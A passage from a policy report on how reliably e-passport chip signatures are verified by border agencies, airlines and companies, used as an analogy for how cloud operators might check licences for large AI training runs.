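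The pilot was meant to let officers spend less time on low-risk passengers and concentrate on others. The government had some reason to think it was harmless. According to a parliamentary record published by Parallel Parliament (2011), the agency had detected nearly 10 per cent more illegal immigrants than in the same period a year earlier. But if traffic elsewhere grew as it had at Heathrow, a rise of about that size could be expected even if performance had not changed. Vine judged the agency's methods for evaluating the pilot inadequate.

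He also said that officers generally continued to check travellers against the watchlist and examine their documents while chip reading was off, so a known criminal using their own name would still have set off an alert. A forged passport in a name that was not on the watchlist was more likely to get through.

Britain then made the checks harder to suspend. The pilot ended at once, and from 7 November the chief executive had to personally authorise any departure from full checks. Ports had to report to the chief executive's office four times a day. By the end of January 2012, no port had asked to suspend the watchlist or fingerprint checks.

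Deactivations of chip reading seem to have almost disappeared. *Immigration Controls* (Brokenshire, 2016), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists 7 for 2013, 3 for 2014 and 3 for 2015, when the border handled more than 100 million transactions a year. In early 2011, ten ports had averaged more deactivations than that every four hours. The counts may not be comparable, since the earlier one could include an officer switching off chip reading at a single desk, while the later one may cover only larger failures. Even so, the fall suggests that recording each suspension and making a senior person answer for it had a large effect.

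In July 2012 a committee of MPs called for the risk-based pilot to return immediately, in a report summarised by UK Parliament (2012). The committee said the Home Office should reassess how many staff it needed if it wanted to check everybody in full.

### Automated gates

Automated gates give border authorities their own reason to verify signatures. The traveller places a passport on a reader, a camera compares the traveller's face with the photograph on the chip, and a barrier opens if they match. In the EU, an official must still supervise the gates and decide whom to admit, but does not normally handle each passport.

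Matching a traveller's face to the photograph on a passport chip is useful only if the photograph is authentic, because a forger who has put his own picture on a chip will match it. A gate can rely on the photograph for face recognition once it has confirmed that the chip's data are authentic and unaltered, according to an article in ICAO TRIP Magazine's *Making Borders More Secure* (2017).

The signature check takes time at a staffed desk and rarely seems to achieve anything there, but at an automated gate it helps the border authority process more passengers with fewer officers. The authority therefore benefits even if the check never catches a forger. A cloud operator would have a comparable reason to verify an AI licence only if its own systems needed information from the licence, such as how much computing power to allocate.

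Gates spread quickly in the 2010s. The magazine cited industry reports of gates at 134 airports in 40 states in August 2014 and 159 airports in 45 states by November 2015. By December 2016, 16 EU countries were using them. These figures do not measure how often signatures were checked, because a gate can open without a signature check if its software allows it.

A gate also makes a cruder decision than an officer does. In *E-Passports*, a 2013 presentation, Rajeshkumar pointed out that a gate must either pass or fail a passport, but the evidence often falls somewhere in between. For example, the border authority may never have exchanged certificates with the issuing state, or its revocation list may be out of date. He suggested treating validation as a series of steps, each of which adds confidence.

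An officer can weigh a partial result against the printed document and the traveller's answers. With an automated gate, someone has to decide beforehand how many steps are enough. Rajeshkumar thought a simple pass or fail would work only if every country whose citizens could use the gates issued e-passports with biometric data and shared its certificates through the directory or something similar.

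The signature matters much less if a government holds its own photograph or fingerprints of the traveller, as it may for its citizens or for people who have registered in advance. A gate can then compare the person with that record and use the passport only to look it up.

An automated gate that lacks the certificate needed to check a passport can stay shut and send the traveller to a staffed desk, which delays them by a few minutes. The officer at the last desk has no such easy alternative, because rejecting the passport could mean detaining the traveller or putting them on a flight home. Being able to send people to a desk probably matters as much as the technology in making full checks practical at gates.

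A badly configured gate is worse than an officer at catching forged passports. If an airport's gates run only the shortened check, because the authority has not collected certificates or because travellers complained that too many passports failed, a forger can use a chip that holds his own photograph and is signed with a home-made key. The gate opens because the chip passes the check and his face matches the photograph, whereas an officer might have noticed poor printing or a nervous traveller. Some gates also examine printed security features, but Rajeshkumar warned that machines did not always verify these reliably and that poor planning could turn an automated border into "convenient backdoor access".

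A passport that passes full verification may still be usable by several people, because an applicant can submit a morphed photograph, which blends the faces of two or more people. If the passport office accepts it, the state signs the blended image and the passport is genuine. In a test by Frontex and Germany's information security office, one of the leading face-recognition programs matched up to six people to a single morphed image. Officers also find such images difficult. The best protection is for the passport office to take the photograph itself, which only a few EU countries did in 2017.

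Frontex also found that many countries with gates in operation had no risk management plan for them. ICAO considers it vital that gates verify the signature in full, but using the directory's data to do so is only a recommended practice.

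## Why genuine passports fail the check

When a signature check fails and an officer admits the traveller anyway, the passport is usually genuine. The most detailed measurements of how often this happens come from Singapore, which has verified e-passports at its borders since 2006. R. Rajeshkumar presented them at several ICAO meetings. He edits the part of ICAO's standard that covers certificates and runs the Singapore company Auctorizium. He was also urging other countries to start checking e-passports, so he had a reason to show that the checks could work.

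### Singapore's success rates

At first the check was hardly worth running, because border systems could verify a signature for only about 1 traveller in 200. About 1 traveller in 20 had an e-passport, and the systems had the data to verify about 1 e-passport in 10. Rajeshkumar put the rate at 1 traveller in 2 by about 2014, which would require at least half of travellers to have e-passports and at least half of those e-passports to be verifiable.

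A genuine passport could fail the check even when the border authority had the right certificate. In *Non-compliant E-Passports* (2016), Rajeshkumar reported on chips from 112 countries, 55 of which had made mistakes in the data. The mistakes affected about 45 per cent of e-passports from those 55 countries and 34 per cent of all e-passports presented at the border. These figures imply that the 55 countries had issued about three-quarters of the e-passports presented, so the problem was not limited to countries whose passports were rarely seen.

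Rajeshkumar (2018), in *E-Passport Validation*, dated the 34 per cent figure to 2012 and said the share had since fallen to 16 per cent as states corrected their mistakes. Rajeshkumar (2017), in *E-Passport Validation*, was still presenting the 34 per cent figure in November 2017.

Singapore adapted its software instead of waiting for those corrections. Rajeshkumar's *E-Passport validation* describes collecting chip data at every air, sea and land border, from the passports of 117 countries. Engineers analysed each defect, changed the software to handle it, installed the new version and started again. The share of e-passports that could not be verified fell from 1 in 3 at the start to 1 in 5,000 by October 2018.

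That rate probably leaves out passports for which Singapore had no certificate. It started at 1 in 3, which matches the share of chips with faulty data, whereas 9 in 10 had failed in the earliest years, when certificates were scarce. If so, a border that has the right certificates can reach a failure rate of 1 in 5,000.

Speed was not an obstacle to checking signatures. Reading a chip took between 4 and 7.5 seconds, and the signature check added less than 0.2 seconds, at most 5 per cent of the total. The American officials who complained about slow chips had a point about the time taken to read them, but a border that already reads the chip saves almost no time by skipping the signature check.

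*E-Passport Validation* (Rajeshkumar, 2019) describes similar trouble at other borders. Several border agencies reported that defective passports affected between 11 and 46 per cent of their validations, depending on where their travellers came from and which cryptographic software the agency used.

### Missing certificates and revocation lists

The simplest reason a genuine passport fails the check is that the border authority has no country signing certificate for the state that issued it. Master lists are signed collections of these certificates, published so that border authorities don't have to request them from each state separately. They have never covered all issuers.

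| Year | Countries issuing e-passports | Countries whose signing certificates were available | Countries with revocation lists in the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | over 135 | 86 | 37 |
| 2022 | over 150 | 107 | 47 |
| 2023 | over 160 | 104 | – |

The first two rows count all published master lists together (Rajeshkumar and Rajeshkumar, 2022, *e-Passport Validation and Fraud Detection*). For 2023, *9 Myths of ePassport Validation* (Rajeshkumar, 2023) counts countries that shared their certificates, which may not be quite the same measure. Coverage stayed at roughly two-thirds throughout because more countries began issuing e-passports about as fast as others began sharing certificates.

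A master list can also include a country but lack some of its certificates. The country's passports then pass or fail the check depending on when they were issued, which must look arbitrary to an officer.

Revocation lists were harder to get. In 2022 a border authority could obtain lists for 63 of more than 150 issuing countries, 47 from the directory and 16 from addresses given in the certificates. If its software treated a missing list as a failure, every e-passport from nearly 90 countries would fail. Border authorities therefore have little choice but to accept most passports without knowing whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate.

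Some of the data in circulation was faulty. In December 2021, Rajeshkumar counted errors in 1,844 of 16,053 document signer certificates (11 per cent), 17 of 395 country signing certificates and 6 of 45 revocation lists. A border authority that downloaded everything available would still have seen some genuine passports fail the check.

### Badly encoded chips

The chips were reliable. The 23 defects Rajeshkumar identified were in how passport offices had structured or written the data, and some were tiny.

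A genuine passport can fail the check if its signature has an extra zero at the front. In the imaginary state of Arcadia, the document signer's public key was 33 and 3, and its signature on Elena Maro's passport was 16. A signature should never have more digits than the first number in the key, so many programs check the length before doing any arithmetic. If Arcadia's software writes the signature as 016, the number is the same but has three digits, and a strict program rejects it. Two real countries made this mistake in some of their RSA signatures.

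Another country used different hash algorithms at two successive stages of signing, although the standard calls for the same one at both. No cryptographic program that Rajeshkumar knew of could verify the resulting signatures. The problem affected 78 per cent of the e-passports seen from that country.

Some states let their document signer certificates expire too soon. Keesing Technologies' *Tracking issues in travel documents*, by the head of the ICAO subgroup on faulty documents, gives several causes. One country wanted to stop using each private key after three months but set the certificate to expire then too. Another country's law limited these certificates to three years, although its passports lasted five.

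A third cause, which is easier to miss, is that a passport can stay valid longer than the certificate used to sign it. Suppose a country issues five-year passports and signs them with certificates valid for five and a half years. If a citizen renews a year early and the passport office adds the unused year to the new passport, that passport is valid for six years. It will fail the signature check for its last six months, even though the renewal was routine.

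Mistakes about identity are more serious, because they affect the link between the passport and the state. Ten countries had issued country signing certificates with a missing or wrong country code. Five had left out the identifier that a reader uses to find the country signing certificate needed to verify the document signer.

### Software that reads the standard differently

The same passport can pass at one airport and fail at another. One standard for signatures has a confusingly worded rule about when to include an empty field, and nine countries left the field out where they should have included it. Some border software accepts passports with this error, while other software reports an invalid signature and treats the passport as fraudulent.

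Sometimes the fault lay with the passport reader rather than the issuer. According to Protocolbench, the passport samples at a 2016 test event were of very good quality, but reader manufacturers still needed to work on implementing the signature check correctly. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office said the results matched what happened at real borders.

ICAO's standard describes in detail how to make a passport but has no section on how an inspection system should treat a faulty one. A separate test specification requires inspection systems to fail any passport with an encoding error, as Rajeshkumar (2025) pointed out in *Updates to Doc 9303*. Systems that follow this specification will reject genuine travellers' passports, while more tolerant systems may fail the test.

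In November 2025 an ICAO advisory group agreed to write functional requirements for inspection systems, including how they should behave when a chip is defective (ICAO, *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report*, 2025). The requirements may become part of the ninth edition of the passport standard, which is due for final approval in June 2027, more than 20 years after Singapore began checking.

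### Defect lists and tolerant software

A border can rescue genuine passports that fail in two ways, and one is much safer than the other.

The first is a defect list. When a signature fails, the software looks up whether passports from that country are known to fail in that way. If they are, and the remaining checks succeed, it accepts the passport. ICAO's standard includes a version of this, called a deviation list. This approach takes little work because engineers only have to recognise a defect, not work around it.

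The weakness is that the signature remains unverified. The other checks, such as comparing the hashes or testing whether the chip is a copy, depend on data that only the signature protects. A forger who knows of a listed defect can therefore make a passport that fails in the same way. Rajeshkumar called this a known attack and said the software could not tell such a forgery from a genuine passport with the defect.

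The second way is to change the software so that it completes the calculation despite the defect. For the Arcadian passport, it would remove the zero from 016, cube 16, divide by 33 and get the correct remainder of 4. This doesn't help a forger, because a false signature still fails without the zero. For the country with two hash algorithms, the software uses the algorithm that the file specifies at each stage.

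A reader can tolerate an odd format without weakening security, as long as it still verifies the data with the issuing state's key. Accepting a failed signature removes that protection for every passport on the list.

Singapore decided not to tolerate a missing certificate identifier or a missing or wrong country code, because forgers could exploit those defects, and it treated passports with them as fraudulent. In 2019 Rajeshkumar named Venezuela and Somalia as countries whose document signer certificates lacked the identifier, so some of their citizens would have come under suspicion for their passport office's mistake. Keesing Technologies' article describes a milder response, treating the document as a passport without a chip. That seems fairer to travellers, though it leaves the officer to find forgeries by looking at the booklet.

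Tolerant software also needs people to maintain it. Engineers have to analyse every new defect, make sure the workaround does not let forgeries through, and deliver the update to each border post. Software inside the passport reader responds fastest, but Rajeshkumar called updates to readers "a nightmare". A central service is easy to update, although each check then depends on the network. A border agency that bought its readers years ago and has no cryptographers may much prefer to use a defect list or do nothing.

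### Ten forgeries among 20,000 alarms

Even a low rate of failures among genuine passports can make an alarm almost meaningless. Suppose travellers present a million e-passports, the signature check detects all 10 forgeries among them, and 2 per cent of the genuine passports fail because of missing certificates or faulty data. Ten forgeries per million is more than the 4 arrests per million that the United States reported. The check would still raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would come from a forged passport.

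An officer who checks 300 travellers in a shift would get six alarms. A forgery would arrive about once every 333 shifts, or every year and a half. If officers spent five minutes investigating each alarm, they would spend about 167 hours for every forgery they found.

The sum changes a great deal with the rate of innocent failures:

| Genuine passports that fail | False alarms per million passports | Alarms for each forgery |
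|---|---|---|
| 34 per cent | 340,000 | 34,000 |
| 2 per cent | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 21 |

The first row uses the share of defective chips in 2012, and the last uses Singapore's rate in 2018. At 21 alarms for each forgery, an officer would get an alarm about once every 16 shifts, and it would be worth sending every traveller who triggered one to secondary inspection.

It also helps to know why each passport failed. Suppose that, of the 20,000 false alarms, 15,000 come from missing certificates, 4,900 from known encoding mistakes and 100 from causes nobody has identified. Software that tolerates the known mistakes clears the 4,900. If 6 of the 10 forgeries imitate passports from countries whose certificates the border has, there are now 106 unexplained failures, and about 1 in 18 of them is a forgery. The other 4 forgeries are still mixed in with the 15,000 genuine passports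 that failed because of missing certificates, and the border can find them only by collecting those certificates.

Although the alarm is wrong 1,999 times in 2,000, it still raises the chance that a passport is forged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. That 50-fold increase justifies another look at the booklet and a question or two, but not detaining anybody.

AI licences would be too few to cause this kind of fatigue. But with so few to check, a regulator might take years to discover a mistake that Singapore would notice in a week of passport checks.

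### Why officers fail open

The European Commission described officers who blame the passport reader when a check fails. They seldom find out when they are wrong, because a forger who gets through won't report the mistake. If they stop a genuine traveller, they hear about it immediately from the traveller and others in the queue. Few officers would want to put a family on a flight home because a passport office had misplaced a zero.

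Automated gates still depend on this judgement, because they most often deal with defects by passing the error to a person. Rajeshkumar described a single officer watching the screens of four to six gates and making a quick decision on each failure, which he warned desensitises officers to possible fraud. Officers can fall back on comparing the face with the photograph, but in one study Australian passport officers got about 15 per cent of comparisons wrong, according to WFDD's *Security Agents Often Miss When Passports Don't Match Faces*.

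Poorly designed screens make the results even harder to interpret. Systems often gave officers all the technical details without explaining them. Rajeshkumar described rules with 21 possible outcomes, which software can reduce to three categories. Sixteen of the outcomes indicate fraud, three are inconclusive and two mean that everything is in order.

Repeated failures can also discredit the chip. Rajeshkumar found that officers lost faith in it and came to believe that anyone could falsify the data. He also reported the opposite mistake, in which a traveller crossed a border with an invented e-passport from a country that did not issue e-passports, apparently because the officer trusted a passport with a chip.

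### Correcting faults at the source

Correcting the passports would help every border, but it would be slow. Many passport offices do not know they have a problem, so ICAO first has to tell them. Even after an office fixes its software, the faulty passports it has already issued stay in use for up to ten years.

ICAO's working group wrote to nine states about chip defects, and by October 2018 seven had replied that they had fixed the defects. But of the 51 letters about faulty travel documents of all kinds that Beer (2023) counted since the work began, 38 were still unanswered.

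ICAO cannot compel states to answer, because its passport specifications do not have the legal force of the standards in Annex 9. ICAO (2026) explained that in practice states comply because they want border officers to accept their passports. That pressure disappears when officers admit travellers whose chips fail the check. Admitting them avoids penalising travellers for a government's mistake, but it also hides the mistake from that government.

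ICAO's experts have been trying for more than 15 years to set up a programme that would let states have their passports tested against the standard, but as of March 2026 it did not exist. The current plan is for ICAO to recognise a network of accredited laboratories that states could choose to use. A system of AI licences could avoid much of this trouble by requiring every regulator to pass a common technical test before cloud operators accepted its first licence.

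Testing would still find plenty to correct in passports. A one-month trial in Finland, in which travellers used digital copies of their passport data, revealed 13 kinds of defect. A new format for the photograph on the chip may add more. Border systems had to be able to read it by January 2026, and issuers have until 2030 to adopt it. Only 52 per cent of sample passports used the new format correctly in a test in Sydney in October 2024, rising to 86 per cent in Singapore in February 2025. But when testers in Singapore deliberately added errors, inspection systems displayed the photograph without warning in 46 per cent of cases.

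## Airlines and other companies as passport checkers

Airline staff usually look at a traveller's passport before any border officer does. Their employer has sold the traveller a ticket and wants to carry them, so airline staff resemble a cloud operator more than border officers do.

### Fines for carrying the wrong passenger

Many states fine airlines that bring in passengers without proper documents, an arrangement known as carrier liability. Britain introduced such fines in 1987, according to Mondaq. *Part II Carriers’ Liability* of the Immigration and Asylum Act 1999 now lets the government charge the owner of a ship or aircraft £2,000 for each passenger who arrives without a valid passport or a required visa or electronic travel authorisation. The American fine was $7,093 per passenger in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Imposition and Collection of Fines*.

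Gilboy's *Implications of Third-Party Involvement in Enforcement* explains that airlines also have to fly inadmissible travellers out of the United States at their own expense. One such passenger can therefore cost an airline far more than it earned from the ticket.

Some passengers destroy their documents during the flight. British officials then use airport camera footage to work out which plane they came on. The airline avoids the fine if it can prove that the passenger showed a valid document at departure, so it has a reason to keep records as well as check documents.

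### What airline staff look at

In *Charging Procedures* (2026), its guide for carriers, Britain's Home Office expects staff to make sure that each passenger has a valid passport, is its rightful holder, and has a visa or travel authorisation if needed. In practice, staff compare the passenger's face with the photograph, read the dates and look for the visa. American rules, reproduced by FindLaw, list much the same checks. The airline does not have to predict whether the border officer will admit the passenger.

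The rules on forged passports are the most relevant to a comparison with signature checks. A British airline is liable for a forgery only if it is "reasonably apparent". The Home Office applies this test by asking what a trained member of staff could detect when "examining it carefully but briefly and without the use of technological aids". Even a magnifying glass counts as an aid, so a chip reader does too. An airline is therefore not liable for carrying a passenger with a convincing forged booklet, even if the forger made the certificate on the chip himself.

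Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1 passenger in 10,000 turns up without a proper document and the airline pays £2,000 each time it fails to notice. Looking at everybody's documents is then worth up to 20p a passenger, which is the cost of 48 seconds of work by an employee paid £15 an hour. Verifying the signature as well would save the airline nothing in fines, because it isn't fined for forgeries that only a signature check can reveal. At Singapore's reading speeds of 4 to 7.5 seconds a chip, the extra check would add between 12 and 22½ minutes of staff time for a flight with 180 passengers.

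The cost of return flights gives airlines only a weak reason to go further, because an airline pays for a return flight only if the border officer at the destination detects the forgery. Until June 2022, American officers did not fully verify digital signatures either, so an airline flying to the United States would rarely have paid for missing a forgery that only the signature could expose.

Checking passport signatures might weaken an airline's legal position. If the airline's passport reader showed an invalid signature and the airline carried the passenger anyway, the government could argue that the forgery had become apparent. The Home Office's test seems to rule out that argument, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against buying the readers.

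It is unclear whether any airline routinely verifies chip signatures, though the industry is moving towards digital document checks. In October 2026 the airlines' trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), gave Air New Zealand and Hong Kong International Airport the first certifications under One ID, a programme meant to let passengers share documents digitally before they travel and use face recognition at the airport (IATA, 2026). An airline could still receive a passport's data early without verifying the chip's signature.

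### Whether the fines worked

The best figures on how fines changed airlines' behaviour are old and come from the agency that imposed them. In a 1998 notice reproduced by the American Immigration Lawyers Association, the US immigration service reported that the number of fine cases involving passengers who had destroyed their documents on the way fell from about 3,000 in 1992 to about 1,200 in 1995. It attributed most of the drop to a 1990 law that raised the fine from $1,000 to $3,000. Airlines responded by training their staff at foreign airports to check documents.

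The explanation for the 60 per cent fall is plausible, but both figures come from after the fine was increased, so they don't show what happened when it went up. The service was also helping to train airline staff during those years, which could have reduced the number of cases whatever the fine. The figures are also counts of fines, which depend on how many cases officials pursue as well as on how many undocumented passengers arrive.

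European data on these fines are inconclusive. Baird (2017) compiled the first comparative statistics, covering 10 European countries from 2000 to 2014, and found that the figures varied widely between countries and over time, partly because records were unreliable.

Research on a different airline fine is a reason for caution. AlphaGalileo's *Are Penalties a Deterrent or a “Price”?* describes what happened after airlines faced penalties for tarmac delays of more than three hours. Some airlines had fewer long delays, but the improvements were generally modest and did not always last. Other airlines cancelled more flights. There was also early evidence that airlines adjusted to the limit, with more delays ending just short of three hours.

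Airlines seem to treat document rules in a similar way. Most look up entry requirements in databases such as Timatic, which IATA sells. IATA acknowledges that governments do not always strictly enforce some requirements, such as having an onward ticket or enough money for the trip. It describes airlines fitting these checks to their own "risk appetite". IATA has a product to promote, but it has little reason to invent this. An airline that has to pay when passengers lack visas, but not when they lack onward tickets, will naturally put its effort into checking visas.

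Fines can also become an ordinary business cost. Mondaq reported that Ryanair told a British court its fines came to more than £400,000 a year. At £2,000 each, that is about 200 passengers, a tiny fraction of the number Ryanair carries. The airline still challenged some of the fines in court.

### Rewards for having a procedure

Governments have increasingly used the fines to make airlines adopt a procedure, and have forgiven some of the mistakes airlines still make. A standard in ICAO's Annex 9, quoted in a Swiss decision published in JAAC (2006), likewise provides that states shall not fine an airline that can show it took adequate precautions.

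The Board of Immigration Appeals (1997) ruled that an airline claiming reasonable diligence to avoid a fine in the United States must prove that it has a procedure for inspecting every passenger's documents and that its staff followed it. Under rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, an airline can also apply for a lower fine if it shows that it screened its passengers, and the government may inspect how it screens them. A proposal in the Federal Register (1996) would have judged each airline's screening by its rate of violations, so that a large airline would not look careless merely because it carried more people.

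Britain offers airlines Approved Gate Check status at individual foreign airports. An airline must pass an audit of its document checks and security there, cooperate with officials and have a satisfactory record. The Home Office then normally waives charges for passengers who arrive without documents, plus up to two other charges a quarter.

These concessions are sensible, because no airline can catch everything. They also mean that the government and the airlines depend on each other. Gilboy described a complex system of exchange between the American immigration service and the airlines it policed. An agency that needs airlines to screen travellers abroad, where it has few staff, may hesitate to punish them.

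Judging by the airline rules, the definition of the offence in an AI licensing law would matter as much as the size of the fine. A penalty for renting chips to an unlicensed developer would probably make cloud operators ask for a licence. But they would have little reason to verify its signature if the law excused them for accepting any convincing forgery.

### Refusing people with unfamiliar documents

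Border officers often accept a passport when the check fails, but airlines sometimes wrongly refuse passengers because they face fines. A stateless writer in the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2023) described how airlines deny boarding to refugees, asylum seekers and stateless people, and blamed laws that penalise airlines for carrying anyone with insufficient documents.

The incentives make this unsurprising. A check-in agent who sees an unfamiliar travel document has a few minutes to decide while other passengers wait. Accepting it could cost the company £2,000, while refusing it may lead only to a lost fare and a complaint. Britain may waive the charge if the passenger later gets refugee status, but the agent cannot know whether that will happen, and the government does not tell the airline which passenger a refund was for.

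Whether a checker accepts a document it cannot verify depends on who bears the losses from each kind of mistake. A cloud operator facing heavy fines might reject genuine licences from regulators it had never dealt with, especially if the customer was small.

### Asking the government instead

The British government has begun to take over part of the airlines' job of judging who may travel. Many visas are now digital, so staff have nothing physical to inspect. The airline sends the passenger's details to the government and receives a coded reply. One code means the passenger may board, and the Home Office accepts it as satisfactory evidence of permission to travel. Other codes mean staff must check for a physical visa or permit.

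The airline needs no cryptography for this, because the government answers from its own records. The reply covers only permission to travel, so staff still have to check that the passport is genuine and belongs to the person holding it, and the British government has no records of its own for most foreign passports.

Under *Part II Carriers’ Liability*, an airline avoids the charge if it could not establish whether the passenger had a digital visa or travel authorisation and it had a reasonable excuse. Parliament has in effect allowed airlines to let passengers board when the checking system breaks down. That is reasonable when the alternative is to ground thousands of travellers because a government computer has crashed. It would be harder to justify the same exception for an AI training run that takes months and could wait a day.

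### Companies and the directory's data

Airlines, banks and other companies need ICAO's permission to use the directory's certificates commercially. ICAO began giving it through a pilot scheme in 2021, during the pandemic, when it wanted more organisations to verify health certificates and travel documents without contact. In its 2025 annual report, ICAO says the pilot began in May 2021. But it gives December 2021 on its website and in a paper written only five months after the December date, so December is more likely.

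The pilot was supposed to last six months. It had 14 companies in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO pilots travelers’ digital ID verification upgrades with PKD support*, and 15 by May. At the end of 2025 it had 50, and their permissions ran until September 2026, when ICAO expected to replace the pilot with a permanent programme for paying companies.

The paid programme did not open on time. By late November 2026, ICAO's *Private sector pilot* page listed the expected launch as 2027, and the governing bodies of ICAO and the directory were still considering the final arrangements. ICAO had set companies a final deadline of 16 August to join the pilot, and still counted 50 participants. It does not name them on the page, so it is unclear whether any are airlines.

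Fifty companies voluntarily signed an agreement to use this data, which suggests demand for it, though some of them probably make software for border authorities or airports. Biometric Update described the early participants as exploring products that could benefit governments and the aviation industry. A firm that sells passport software differs from a cloud operator because its customers are paying for verification.

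ICAO lets participants validate documents only within travel-related processes. An airline checking in a passenger plainly qualifies, but a bank opening an account does not seem to. The bank would have to get certificates elsewhere, for example from a master list that a state publishes under terms allowing commercial use.

### Reading passport chips by phone

Many phones can read a passport chip, so a company can check a passport without meeting its holder. The customer photographs the data page with the company's app to unlock the chip, then holds the phone against the passport while the app reads the data.

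The company should verify the signature on its own server, because the customer controls the phone and could tamper with the app. The customer photographs their face, and software compares the picture with the signed photograph from the chip. If the passport supports it, the server can also test through the phone whether the chip is a copy.

Governments have also used phones this way. EU citizens living in Britain who applied to stay after Brexit did not have to post their passports if they scanned the chip with an official app.

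The signature check appeals to banks because it can replace a more expensive way of identifying new customers, which they have to do anyway. Without the chip, somebody has to examine the passport at a branch or study photographs of it for signs of forgery. Suppose, to use invented prices again, that examining photographs costs £1.50 per applicant and a chip check costs 15p. If 3 applicants in 10 cannot complete the chip check and need the older method as well, the average cost is 60p, a saving of 90p per applicant. The bank would save money as long as more than 1 applicant in 10 completed the chip check.

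That makes missing certificates and badly encoded chips a much smaller obstacle than at a border. If the bank can't verify an applicant's chip, it can use the older check instead, as an automated gate sends a traveller to a staffed desk, and it still saves money on everyone else.

Airlines could benefit in the same way if passengers verified their passports at home and spent less time at the check-in desk. Biometric Update reported that the directory's new system should give airlines and airports new ways to authenticate documents remotely by smartphone. However, much of the saving would come from reading the passport's details correctly, which does not require a valid signature. An airline might not check the signature unless it also used the chip's photograph to recognise the passenger's face.

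An AI licence could similarly save a cloud operator money if it replaced part of a review the operator would otherwise have to do, such as finding out who the developer is and what it plans to train. If the operator has no such review, the signature check is an extra cost and may keep a large customer waiting.

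## Whether a cloud operator would have reason to check a licence

Airlines check passports because governments fine them for carrying passengers without one. Proposals for AI licences are often vague about what similar reason a cloud operator would have to check a licence, and many do not include such a check at all.

### What the proposals ask of operators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme in which a data centre operator's job would be much like a border officer's. National regulators would license large training projects (above 10^24 FLOP, for example), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. An operator could not supply computing power to an unlicensed company or for an unlicensed project, and would have to report customers' frontier training runs. An operator that broke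 the rules could lose money or its own licence.

A new international body would certify countries whose AI regulators met common standards, following the model of ICAO's audits. Countries could then refuse AI products from those without certification. A cloud operator could use the certifications to decide which regulators to trust, but would still need a way to tell a genuine licence from a forgery.

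*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a law that would make operators withhold computing power until a developer proved it had notified the government or obtained approval. A signed licence would be one form of proof. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes that cloud providers give large-scale access only to verified, approved users.

Other proposals ask operators to identify customers or report on them, but not to check for permission. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends identity checks like those banks carry out, partly so that the American government can learn of worrying advances. The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would have cloud providers identify customers and report how much computing power they use, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*. *Domestic frontier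 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that developers obtain approval in advance and that data centres report usage.

An operator that only has to report a training run still gets paid for it, so it has less reason to ignore it. But the government then has to read the report and act on it before the training finishes.

Some proposals treat the operator mainly as a party to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks for ways to confirm that a data centre is not being used for large training runs. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let an international body monitor training runs declared by states and order a pause.

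*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training, five would require reports on the use of computing power, and seven would send inspectors to data centres. Only two would have compute providers verify their customers, and of these only ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* would also require prior approval. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not commercial obstacles. A technically sound check could still fail because the operator wants to keep its customers.

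The nearest American rule is an export rule that the Commerce Department issued on 19 November 2026. It sets licence requirements for remote access to advanced chips, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies linked to China and certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* estimates the threshold at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The supplier or the data centre needs this licence, not the developer, so operators have to investigate their customers, but the customers have no licence to show them.

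Recent American safety measures have focused more on finished models. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend a dangerous model at the Commerce Department's request, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* An executive order in June set up a voluntary government review before release, which *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* likens to parts of a licensing regime.

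### The steps of a licence check

Suppose that Arcadia, the imaginary state whose passport served as an example earlier, licenses a developer called Northlight to carry out one training run of up to 10^26 operations. Northlight wants to rent 20,000 chips for 100 days from an operator in another country. The check could go like this:

1. Northlight sends the licence with its booking. The file names the regulator, the developer, the project, the permitted number of operations and the expiry date, and contains Northlight's public key.
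2. The operator verifies the signature with its own copy of the Arcadian regulator's certificate, and makes sure the regulator has not revoked the certificate or the licence.
3. It confirms that its own government recognises Arcadian licences.
4. It checks that the licence will still be valid when the run ends.
5. It asks Northlight to sign a fresh random number, and confirms that the company signing the contract is the company on the licence.
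6. It compares the booking with the permitted scale.
7. It grants the capacity, or refuses and tells the regulator.

Aviation has a precedent for the third step. Trager and colleagues point out that China accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Cloud operators could not sensibly judge whether Arcadia's AI regulator meets such a standard, so a government or an international body would have to give operators a list of regulators whose licences they can accept.

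The sixth step is harder than it looks because chips rarely run at full speed. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, 20,000 of them could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 in 100 days, which is over Northlight's limit. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 7 × 10^25, well within the limit. An operator that relied on the theoretical maximum would turn away a customer who intended to obey the rules.

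The operator could instead accept the booking and count the operations as the run proceeds. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists several ways to estimate the number, including counters on the chips, traffic between machines and electricity use. If Northlight ran its chips at 60 per cent of full speed, it would reach its limit on the 97th day, and the operator could stop the run then. Cloud providers can restrict or shut off access at any stage, as *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes, whereas a border officer usually gets only one chance to stop a traveller.

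Unlike a passport, a licence with a limit on computing power can also be used up. Northlight could show the same file to three operators and perform 3 × 10^26 operations, because each operator would see a valid signature and a booking within the limit. The regulator could prevent this by naming the operator in the licence. The scheme from Trager and colleagues would already require developers to tell regulators what hardware they planned to use.

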